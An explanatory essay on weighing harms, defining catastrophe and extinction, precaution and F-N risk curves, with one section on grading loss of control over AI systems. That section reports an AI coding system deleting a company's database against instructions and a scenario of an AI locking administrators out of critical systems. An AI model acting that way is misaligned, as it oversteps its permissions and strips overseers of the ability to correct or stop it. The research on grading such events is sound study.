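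One of the defenders' replies, which Tomlin discusses and credits partly to Victor Tadros, is to match claims in order. We first check whether the other side has enough serious claims to match the strongest claim, and then move to the next strongest. In the lifeboat case, the ten severe impairments match the death, and the 100 mild ones can then decide in favour of Group A, so the crew keeps going, which seems right. The drawback is that once the deaths on both sides are matched, a single headache could decide whether hundreds of thousands of people live. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, distinguishes such "local" views of relevance from "global" ones.

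*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, a reply to Horton, concedes that one side of the dilemma would be devastating, since a losing group could then win after gaining fewer and weaker claims than its rival. But it maintains that a limited view can avoid this, and that the reversal when groups combine is unavoidable but not devastating. Mann has also defended Voorhoeve's account against Tomlin. Tomlin himself gave up this form of limited aggregation and thought the remaining choice was between accepting full aggregation and finding a better limited version.

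He also doubts that the procedure suits public budgets. A hospital with $1 million could pay for two life-saving operations or a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could treat any two of the patients together, so no individual strictly competes with any other, even though the patients look like two competing groups. The same is true of a government that spends part of its safety budget on aircraft and part on banks.

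### Life before everything else

A simpler way to protect the few is to give life lexical priority, so that no amount of a lesser harm outweighs one death. The name comes from dictionaries, where a word's second letter affects its place only among words with the same first letter. Some versions are modest, such as Temkin's view that "lives have lexical priority over lollipop licks". A strict version would also rank one death as worse than any amount of blindness or paralysis.

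Even the modest version is hard to accept when risks are tiny. Suppose a bank could end an outage a day early by sending an engineer to a data centre at night, and the drive gives her a one in ten million chance of dying. If the outage threatens nobody's life, the trip increases the expected number of deaths, so under this rule no number of inconvenienced customers could justify it. Almost every decision slightly changes somebody's chance of dying, so an official who followed the rule would make nearly every decision on those differences alone. Convenience, money and even serious injuries would almost never matter.

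The obvious remedy, ignoring risks below some threshold such as one in a million per person, could lead the official to ignore deaths. If an outage gave each of two million customers a risk just below that threshold, almost two of them would die on average. Applying the threshold to the total risk would avoid this problem, but a company could then divide a dangerous project into parts whose risks each fell below the threshold.

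Norcross (1998) uses small risks to argue for full aggregation in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. He starts from the judgment, which he thinks most people share, that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of dying, which would kill five people on average. He adds that it is better for the five million to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for a day. People do seem to accept such risks, for example when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. If both judgments are right and transitivity holds, one death is better than five million headaches.

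An opponent can question whether it is better for one person to face certain death than for five million people each to face a tiny danger. The answer depends on whether we compare people's prospects before the event or what has happened to them afterwards.

### Prospects before the event and outcomes after it

Johann Frick defends looking at prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and two vaccines are available. One would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death.

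Before the outcomes are known, each child's prospects may well be better with the riskier vaccine, and a parent who thought only of her own child might choose it. Frick concludes that we can justify this vaccine to every child. Afterwards, about 1,000 children will be dead. If we compare the strongest individual complaints at that point, the safer vaccine was the right choice, because death is much worse than a limp. Philosophers call the first approach *ex ante* and the second *ex post*.

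Looking only at outcomes is a particular problem for people who also refuse to aggregate losses. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that their principles would rule out all action if applied to ordinary conduct. Driving, building houses and delivering parcels all impose some risk on others, and somebody will eventually die. That person's complaint will always be greater than that of anyone who had to wait longer for a parcel. Looking at prospects helps, because most people gain more from deliveries than they lose from the small added risk.

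But *ex ante* judgments can depend too much on what people happen to know. Suppose that a genetic test could identify the 1,000 children whom the riskier vaccine will fail to protect. Those children would then face certain death with that vaccine, and we could no longer justify it to them. Yet the number of deaths would be the same with or without the test. Similarly, the victims of Norcross's governor have just as strong a complaint even though he never learned their names.

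The *ex ante* approach can also favour one known victim over many unknown ones. Suppose we can either cure one patient who would otherwise certainly die or protect a million people who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Protecting the million would save 100 lives on average. But if we compare the patient's prospects with those of each other person separately, the patient has by far the strongest claim.

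Horton raises a further difficulty for limited aggregation, which arises over a series of choices. Imagine a town of a million people that faces 1,000 emergencies. Each time, a different person will die unless everyone else has a headache for a day. If the town saves the life every time, nobody dies but nearly everyone has headaches for 1,000 days, or almost three years. If it never does, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Many people would prefer that risk to three years of headaches, yet limited aggregation requires saving the life in each emergency.

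Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, argues that this kind of challenge relies on principles about how choices at different times must fit together, not on risk. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with common views about when people may favour themselves. If he is right, each of the town's choices can be right even though their combined result is bad, but this view demands a lot of the residents with headaches.

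### Lockout against Crash

Suppose that an official can prevent either Lockout or Crash but not both. In one version of Lockout, all two million customers are merely inconvenienced. In another, 40 of them also cannot buy medicine and suffer a permanent, severe disability, though nobody dies. Assume that ten such disabilities are as bad as one death and serious enough to count against it. If the official judges by outcomes, the views give these answers:

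| View | Everyone merely inconvenienced | 40 customers disabled | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Depends on how bad the average inconvenience is | Prevent Lockout | Total harm |
| Limited aggregation | Prevent Crash | Prevent Lockout | Number of people with grave losses |
| Strongest single complaint | Prevent Crash | Prevent Crash | The worst-off person |
| Strict lexical priority for life | Prevent Crash | Prevent Crash | Number of deaths |

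A full aggregationist has to estimate how much the average customer lost. The three victims of Crash lost about 44,000 days of life in total, on the earlier assumption about their ages. The two million customers' combined loss would equal that if the lockout was as bad for each of them as losing about 32 minutes of healthy life. Customers who spent five days borrowing money and waiting on hold might say it was worse than that, which would rank Lockout first.

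On Voorhoeve's account, the inconvenience would not count against a death even if the bank had two billion customers. The 40 disabled customers change the answer because their losses are grave enough to count and together equal four deaths. If there were only 20 disabled customers, their losses would equal two deaths, and a limited aggregationist would again prevent Crash. A full aggregationist would also count everyone else's inconvenience, and would prevent Lockout instead if that inconvenience were as bad as losing about ten minutes of healthy life per customer.

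If four customers died because they could not get medicine, all four views would rank Lockout first, provided that the number of people affected breaks ties between equally strong complaints.

If claims are judged by each person's prospects, the answer depends on what is known about who will die. Suppose a million passengers use the type of machine that will fail in Crash, and nobody can tell which three will die. Each has a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of death. At the American value of a statistical life, avoiding that risk is worth $42.60 to each passenger, slightly less than the $50 assumed earlier for five days of inconvenience. Compared one to one, an inconvenienced customer then has a slightly stronger claim than a passenger. But if the official knows that the three victims will be aboard one small aircraft, each faces certain death, and Crash takes priority by a wide margin.

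The customers who need medicine may also know that they are the ones at risk. If 4,000 of them depend on daily medicine and have no other way to pay for it, and 40 of those become severely disabled, each has a 1 in 100 chance of a severe disability. If ten such disabilities count as much as one death, that risk is more than 300 times as bad as an unidentified passenger's. Averaging the harm across all two million customers would hide this risk.

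Financial regulators already collect some of the figures these views require. European incident reports cover the number of clients affected and the cost, which would help a full aggregationist estimate the total harm. British impact tolerances come closer to limited aggregation, because they depend on whether any client suffers harm that is difficult to recover from. But to apply Voorhoeve's procedure to a real outage, an official would also need to know how many customers went without medicine and what happened to them, and neither set of rules requires banks to count these customers.

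## What sets a catastrophe apart from a very large harm

Extinction kills about 2.7 billion times as many people as Crash, the technical failure that kills three. Even philosophers who refuse to add up minor harms, such as headaches, across people would rank extinction far worse. Philosophers disagree about whether the end of humanity is bad only because 8 billion people die, or also in some further way that the death toll leaves out.

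### A number, a kind or a lost future

People who call a disaster catastrophic may have any of three ideas in mind:

- Number: it kills more than a certain number of people, or destroys more than a certain sum.
- Kind: whoever or whatever it strikes can never recover.
- Lost prospects: it takes away most of the good future that its victims, or humanity, could have had.

A fifth invented case helps distinguish them. Suppose a pandemic kills a billion people, and the world's population, economy and institutions recover completely within a century.

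| Idea | Release (60 deaths) | Pandemic with full recovery | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Far too few for any global definition | Enough for most definitions | Enough for all |
| Kind | Irreversible for the victims | Irreversible for the dead, but humanity recovers | Irreversible for humanity |
| Lost prospects | The victims lose theirs | The dead lose theirs, and humanity loses some time | Humanity loses all of them |

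Irreversibility is a poor test of catastrophe unless it specifies what has to recover. Every death is irreversible, so Crash meets the test with three deaths. The loss of a beetle species also meets it, though hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe. If humanity is what has to recover, the pandemic fails the test because humanity recovers, even though a billion people die.

Humanity could also lose its prospects without anyone dying. For example, a world government that nobody could ever remove might rule out most of the good futures open to us.

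### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book they edited in 2008, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković count a disaster with 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe and exclude one with 10,000, but they draw no line in between. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gives their threshold more precisely than they did, as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

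Later definitions mostly use a share of the world's population. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues) sets the threshold at the death of about a tenth of the population. *Climate Endgame* (Luke Kemp and colleagues, 2022) sets it at the death of a quarter, together with severe disruption of global systems such as food supply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses about a tenth, but it counts everyone affected and adds that humanity must be able to recover. An American law from 2022 gives no number and covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025).

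| Definition | Threshold | At today's population |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | About 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | 0.1% of people |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | About 10% die | 800 million deaths |
| Kemp and colleagues | 25% die, with severe disruption | 2 billion deaths |
| Grey and Segerie | About 10% affected, with recovery possible | 800 million people affected |
| American law of 2022 | Significant harm to civilisation worldwide | No number |

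Whether the 1918 flu counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. It killed 50–100 million people, perhaps 3–6% of everyone alive. That is a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's definition, but it falls short of a threshold of a tenth of the population killed. Grey and Segerie list the flu as a catastrophic event, which fits their definition only because it infected far more people than it killed. Covid-19, with about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the World Health Organization's estimate, meets only the lowest numerical threshold.

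If catastrophes are defined by the number of people affected, much milder events also qualify. If 400 banks the size of the one in Lockout failed for the same five days, 800 million customers would lose access to their money. That would affect about a tenth of the world's population, even if nobody died.

Measuring severity by the share of humanity killed makes the same number of deaths count for less as the population grows. A hundred million people were about a tenth of humanity in 1800 and are about an eightieth now, but their deaths would be no less bad. The share makes more sense as a rough guide to whether civilisation could recover, in which case it is a proxy for irreversibility.

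### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

Bostrom's own work on extinction relies on kinds of harm, with no death threshold at all. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover, which gave a grid of six cells. The version in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, from 2013, has fifteen:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
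|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming by 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential catastrophe |

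"Trans-generational" harms affect many generations, and "pan-generational" ones affect all or nearly all future generations. A "crushing" harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Probability would be a third axis, alongside scope and severity.

Only the bottom right cell covers existential catastrophes. For Bostrom, an existential catastrophe either ends intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. Humanity could survive but lose its potential by never developing advanced technology, by using it to build something irreparably bad, or by building something good and later ruining it. He considers these outcomes comparable in seriousness to extinction. But he would not necessarily call it a catastrophe if people gradually changed into a different species with lives worth having.

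The last point also affects the invented case. Extinction "ends humanity", but Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways, without clearly agreeing on its meaning. Someone who cares about the biological species would count its replacement as a loss even if Bostrom did not.

On the 2013 grid, Lockout is a local, endurable harm. Crash and Release both fall in the local, crushing cell, which also contains genocide. The same cell therefore covers three deaths, 60 deaths and several million, so an official choosing between disasters would still need to count the deaths.

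The pandemic that kills a billion people before humanity recovers is harder to place. In the older grid it would be global and "endurable", because Bostrom judges recovery at the level of humanity. He puts a conventional world war and a decade of Nazi-style rule in the same cell. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, that this demotes violence on a planetary scale and sets the bar for "existential" needlessly high. Bostrom had already written that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that such events can be terminal for persecuted groups. His classification is consistent, though the word "endurable" is a strange choice for a disaster of this size.

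A smaller flaw in the severity axis is that its columns overlap, because an imperceptible harm is also endurable. *A New Typology of Risks*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, makes this criticism of both Bostrom's grid and an earlier one he made with Ćirković.

### Parfit's two wars

The best-known argument that extinction is more than a large death toll comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people see a greater difference between peace and the smaller war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the wars was very much greater.

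By deaths alone, most people would be right. At today's population the smaller war kills 7.92 billion people, and the larger one kills 80 million more. To reverse the ranking, the argument needs several premises, some of which Parfit leaves unstated in the passage:

1. The survivors of the smaller war would rebuild civilisation.
2. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so most of history could still be ahead.
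3. Future lives would mostly be worth living.
4. It is bad if those lives never happen, even though nobody will exist to miss them.
5. The value of lives adds up, so a future with more good lives is better.

Parfit did not think everyone had to accept the last premise. Someone who cared less about the number of lives could still regret the end of the sciences, the arts and moral progress.

Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, at least 10 million billion lives of normal length are still to come. That is more than a million times the number of people killed in the smaller war. Even if each future life counted for only a millionth of a present one, the difference between the two wars would still be larger than the smaller war's toll.

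The premise that survivors would recover is less secure. If they have a 40% chance of rebuilding, the smaller war destroys 60% of the expected value of the future, and the larger war destroys the other 40% as well. The greater difference is then between peace and the smaller war, even for someone who values future lives as Parfit did. His ranking holds only if the chance of recovery is above about 50%. Grey and Segerie cite researchers who consider a permanent collapse possible but extremely unlikely, which would support him, but nobody has observed a recovery from the loss of 99% of the world's population.

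Bostrom calculates that, if all the premises hold, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. He proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. His calculation assumes, as he acknowledges, that the value of lives adds up and that it does not depend on whether the people already exist, and critics have attacked both assumptions.

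### People who will never be born

Finneron-Burns approaches extinction through Scanlon's contractualism, which judges an act by the objections that individuals could raise. She considers four things that might make extinction wrong:

- It would prevent many people from being born.
- Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- People would suffer psychological trauma.

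She accepts only the last two as reasons, because only they give somebody a complaint. A person who never exists cannot be harmed by not existing, and so has no complaint. On this view, the larger of Parfit's wars is worse by 80 million deaths and the suffering that goes with them. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, extinction might wrong no one.

Johann Frick also denies that the absence of future people makes extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that neither philosopher's moral theory rules out the possibility that future people have a claim to exist.

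That reply has the awkward consequence that a couple who decide against having a child, even for good reasons, would seem to be turning down somebody's claim. But ignoring people who do not yet exist is awkward too. Most of us think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to have a short life of constant agony, which is hard to explain if the child's interests count for nothing beforehand.

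In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick suggests a way to avoid the dispute. He thinks humanity is valuable in itself, so we have reason to keep it going whether or not doing so benefits the people who will be born. Extinction could then be bad in a way that the smaller war is not, and nobody would have to calculate the total value of future lives to show it.

In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Emma Curran grants that reducing the risk of catastrophe may do an enormous amount of expected good, but she objects to adding up that good across people. She argues that each future person typically has an extremely weak claim to the help. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and the same money could instead save a patient who will otherwise die. The programme improves each future person's prospects by at most one in a million. Limited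 aggregationists, who think that sufficiently weak claims don't count against a death, could refuse to add these claims together, however many future people there are.

Curran's argument is about whom we should help, and it mostly doesn't bear on how bad the outcome would be. It also faces the familiar problem of weighing one known patient against many unidentified victims, because the same programme would, on average, save 8,000 people who are alive now.

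The dispute about unborn people is more fundamental, because it determines whether extinction differs in kind from a very large harm. Extinction is about eight times as bad as the billion-death pandemic if only existing people matter and humanity has no value beyond theirs, but millions of times as bad if future lives matter as much as Bostrom assumes.

### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about most people. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. The average answer on whether the world improves when a happy person comes into existence was close to neutral, at 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

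In their main experiment, Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then chose which difference was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

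The researchers assigned participants at random to one of five versions:

- Control: the three outcomes with no further comment.
- Animals: the catastrophes kill zebras.
- Sterilisation: people become unable to have children, but nobody dies.
- Salience: the text asks participants to consider long-term consequences, and mentions that humanity could recover if some people survive.
- Utopia: unless everyone dies, humanity eventually enjoys a very long future that is better than today in every conceivable way.

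They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
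| Animals | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people believe. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra results fit the focus on immediate victims, but the sterilisation result was not statistically significant in the American sample. The salience version supports the neglect of the long term, because adding a few sentences doubled the share of participants in both countries who judged extinction uniquely bad.

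That doubling has another possible explanation. The control version leaves out whether the survivors recover. A participant who expected civilisation to collapse for good after losing 80% of its people could value the future highly and still think the 80% catastrophe was the bigger step. The salience text describes recovery as possible, and the utopia text guarantees it. Some of the change could therefore come from new information about the scenario rather than from attention to a future that people had forgotten.

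The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, about a third of the Oxford students in the control version. The group devoted to existential risk came partly from an effective altruism newsletter, and the results include only 65 of its answers. Those answers fit the members' commitments, which suggests that the question measures something real but doesn't show that the answers are correct.

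Newer surveys suggest that even people who think extinction would be terrible don't give it the priority that Bostrom's arithmetic implies. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 Americans and 143 people in China. About 70% in each country said extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. The median estimate of its chance this century was 5% in the American sample and 15% in the Chinese one. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

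How Americans prioritize extinction risk depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When they asked a different sample of Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a danger to a single city of a million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction they required before making it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how they ranked extinction against other issues. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change the ranking either. People may not form these priorities by multiplying, or they may give more weight to those who are suffering now,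 a possibility that Coleman and colleagues did not examine closely.

### Precaution against the worst case

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing disasters before philosophers settle any of this. One approach is the precautionary principle, which in its broad form calls for action against a possible danger before anyone has proved it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a longtime critic of that version, argues that it forbids every option, because regulating a technology and leaving it alone both create risks. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defends two narrower principles.

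Under the principle for irreversible harm, governments should pay something extra to keep their options open while they learn more. Suppose a new industrial process would bring a country £20 billion, but has a 1 in 10 chance of permanently destroying fisheries worth £150 billion. A year's research would cost £2 billion, including the cost of the delay, and would reveal whether the process would destroy the fisheries.

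- Start now: £20 billion − (0.1 × £150 billion) = £5 billion
- Wait, then start only if it is safe: (0.9 × £20 billion) − £2 billion = £16 billion

Waiting is worth £11 billion more than starting now, although starting now also looks worthwhile. If the fisheries could recover quickly and cheaply, the country could start at once and stop if it saw damage. The case for waiting also depends on the country learning something in the meantime.

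Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm comes in different strengths. Under the mildest version, officials should take the full expected harm of unlikely disasters seriously, because people tend to ignore such disasters. Under a stronger version, society would pay more than the expected loss for protection, as a homeowner does for fire insurance. The strongest version is for cases in which nobody can estimate the probabilities. Officials would then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that philosophers and economists call maximin.

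Maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, works badly when the same worst outcome is possible whatever we do. Bostrom points out that no policy can remove every risk of extinction, so extinction is the worst case under all of them. Following the rule would then mean choosing whichever policy gave people the best time before extinction.

Precautions also do harm. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to phase out nuclear power faster, partly to avoid a catastrophe. In a 2019 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power killed about 1,100 more people a year. A precaution can even risk the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent. For example, a ban on medical research that might create a dangerous virus could also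 stop scientists from developing a vaccine against a natural one. A permanent, worldwide ban on advanced technology could itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity would survive but never reach its potential.

Sunstein accepts this objection and tells officials to consider the costs of precautions and the catastrophic risks of every option. That makes his principles much more defensible than the broad one, but less decisive. When both acting and waiting could lead to disaster, officials must still compare probabilities and outcomes, often with very little evidence about either.

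### Grading the loss of control over AI

Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research asked how bad an event had to be for the term to apply, because existing definitions disagreed. Some require that people have no clear way to regain control, while others could include an AI that cheats on a test.

They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lost control, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They then graded each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The result was three categories:

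| Category | Description | Boundary | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

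In one example of a deviation, an AI coding system deleted a company's entire database despite instructions to change nothing. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and operations at hospitals and ports nearly stop before people manage to take the systems offline.

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 American assessment of threats to the country, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They found no number in the literature for the upper boundary, so they based it on the idea of existential catastrophe and placed its line on their graph only for illustration. They say none of the boundaries is meant to be exact.

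The two boundaries therefore use different ideas of catastrophe, with the lower based on an amount of money and the upper on a permanent loss of humanity's future. Results near the lower boundary can look odd. If an AI system that nobody could control killed 60 people, as many as the attackers kill in Release, the deaths would be valued at $852 million using the American value of a statistical life. With no other damage, that would count as a deviation, a category Stix and colleagues describe as "harm or inconvenience". Reaching the next category would take 99 deaths.

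Monetary cost is an equally poor guide near the top of the graph, which ends at $550 trillion. At $1 million per death, roughly the value of a statistical life at the world's average income, the billion-death pandemic would cost $1,000 trillion, too much to fit on the graph. Yet if an AI system had caused it, the event would still be bounded, because humanity would recover.

Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately from severity, so they used the same dollar figure for both. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and a brief disaster looks the same on the graph as a slow one that costs as much. They consider this acceptable for their 12 scenarios and invite others to find a better measure.

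Persistence would differ from irreversibility even if it were measured well. Stix and colleagues illustrate persistence with a row of dominoes that someone stops partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. If an AI system released a deadly gas and engineers switched it off within a minute, it would score low on persistence, even though the deaths would be permanent.

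## Comparing technologies by severity and probability together

A chemical plant might have a fatal fire once in a few centuries and a gas leak that kills hundreds once in many thousands of years. A regulator who sets a risk limit for the plant has to consider both accidents and everything in between. Severity scales leave out how often each harm happens, so regulators of industrial sites often use an F-N curve, a graph of how often accidents that kill N or more people occur.

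### How an F-N curve works

Suppose that engineers expect four kinds of fatal accident at an invented plant:

- Fire: 3 deaths, with a 1 in 500 chance each year
- Explosion: 10 deaths, 1 in 2,000
- Gas leak by day: 60 deaths, 1 in 20,000
- Gas leak at night: 400 deaths, 1 in 20,000

To draw the curve, we start with the worst accident and add the others one at a time. The chance of 400 or more deaths is 1 in 20,000. Both leaks kill at least 60 people, so the chance of 60 or more deaths is 2 in 20,000, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the explosion gives a chance of about 1 in 1,700 for ten or more deaths, and adding the fire gives about 1 in 385 for three or more. With deaths along the bottom and frequency up the side, the curve falls in steps from the top left to the bottom right. Both axes normally rise in tenfold steps so that very large and very rare accidents fit on the graph.

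The best-known British limit comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 document in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains how it makes decisions. HSE proposes that the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE still relies on the framework that contains this limit.

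The criterion gives only one point on the graph. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator wrote for its inspectors and has since withdrawn, extends it by assuming that the point lies on a line with a slope of −1. On that line, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer, so deaths multiplied by frequency always give the same number:

- 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01
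- Limit for N or more deaths = 0.01 ÷ N

A steeper line reflects extra aversion to large accidents. With a slope of −2, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be 100 times less frequent. Dutch planners have used a line of this slope for hazardous plants, with limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten or more people and 1 in 10 million a year for those that kill a hundred or more.

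If we draw both lines through HSE's point, the invented plant compares with them like this:

| Deaths | Plant's yearly frequency | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1 in 385 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 18 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 60 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 400 or more | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 320,000 |

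The plant meets HSE's published criterion, because accidents with 50 or more deaths are expected with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. But the night leak is twice as frequent as the first line allows and 16 times as frequent as the steeper line allows. The steeper line is also more lenient than the first for accidents with fewer than 50 deaths, because the two lines cross at 50 deaths.

The choice of slope changes how Crash and Release compare. With the probabilities assumed earlier, each causes 0.3 expected deaths a year. Under the line with slope −1, both exceed the allowed frequency by a factor of 30. Under the steeper line, Crash exceeds it by a factor of less than 2 and Release by a factor of 36.

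One reason to treat Release as worse is that sixty deaths at once can overwhelm a hospital or devastate a small town in a way that 20 separate accidents would not. But each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one, and a regulator who spends more per life on preventing large accidents will save fewer people with the same budget. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE mentions research that questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight, and prefers to use expected deaths.

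The expected number of deaths per year is the sum of the frequencies on the curve for every value of N. For the line with slope −1, counting accidents with up to 1,000 deaths, this is about 0.075. The guidance sets its boundary at 75,000, which is presumably the same figure per million years. The invented plant causes 0.034 expected deaths a year, so it passes this test even though its night leak exceeds the limit on the graph.

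"Intolerable" also does not necessarily mean that a site has to close. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion. Its guidance called the region above the limit "uncomfortably high" and made it voluntary for operators to reduce purely societal risk.

### Extending a limit made for one site

HSE based its criterion on a political judgment about Canvey Island, an area on the Thames with several large industrial installations. After a series of improvements, ministers judged the risk to people living nearby to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

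The limit also depends on what counts as one activity. HSE applies it, for example, to a single company's plants at one location or to one pipeline. If a country had 1,000 such sites, each exactly at the limit, it could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about once every five years.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American rocket launches. Regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowance hardly changed, rising from 90 to 100 in a million, even though the new limit looks more than three times as lenient.

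Koessler and colleagues also cite a survey of official limits on the yearly probability of accidents with 1,000 deaths. A British body considered 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances. A Swiss agency considered 1 in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. Differences in what each limit covers may explain some of the gap, but British and Swiss attitudes to large accidents probably don't differ enough to explain the rest.

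Extending HSE's line to Extinction gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. Even if the line were right, nobody could demonstrate such a low probability. The line also treats 8 billion deaths as 160 million times as bad as 50, which leaves out any further loss from the end of humanity. HSE thinks society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". A sloping line is incompatible with that view because it allows any accident that is rare enough.

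Lockout does not appear on an F-N curve because it kills nobody directly. A regulator could draw a similar curve for outages that affect N or more customers, but would still need a way to compare the two curves.

### Nuclear power and other hazards

American officials used F-N curves to compare technologies in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how reactor safety had until then relied on cautious design and several layers of protection, without accident probabilities. Officials wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely, but commercial reactors in the United States had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which was too few to show this. By a common rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in n. For 200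 reactor-years, that is about 1 meltdown in 67 reactor-years.

The study's team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, therefore broke accidents into chains of smaller failures that engineers had some data on. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, they happen together about once in 100,000 years. After thousands of such calculations, the team put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most meltdowns to kill few or no people.

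The summary set the results for 100 reactors beside other dangers in the United States. These were some of its estimates of how often each would kill many people:

| Hazard | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | Every 2 years | Every 2,000 years |
| Fires | Every 7 years | Every 200 years |
| Earthquakes | Every 20 years | Every 50 years |
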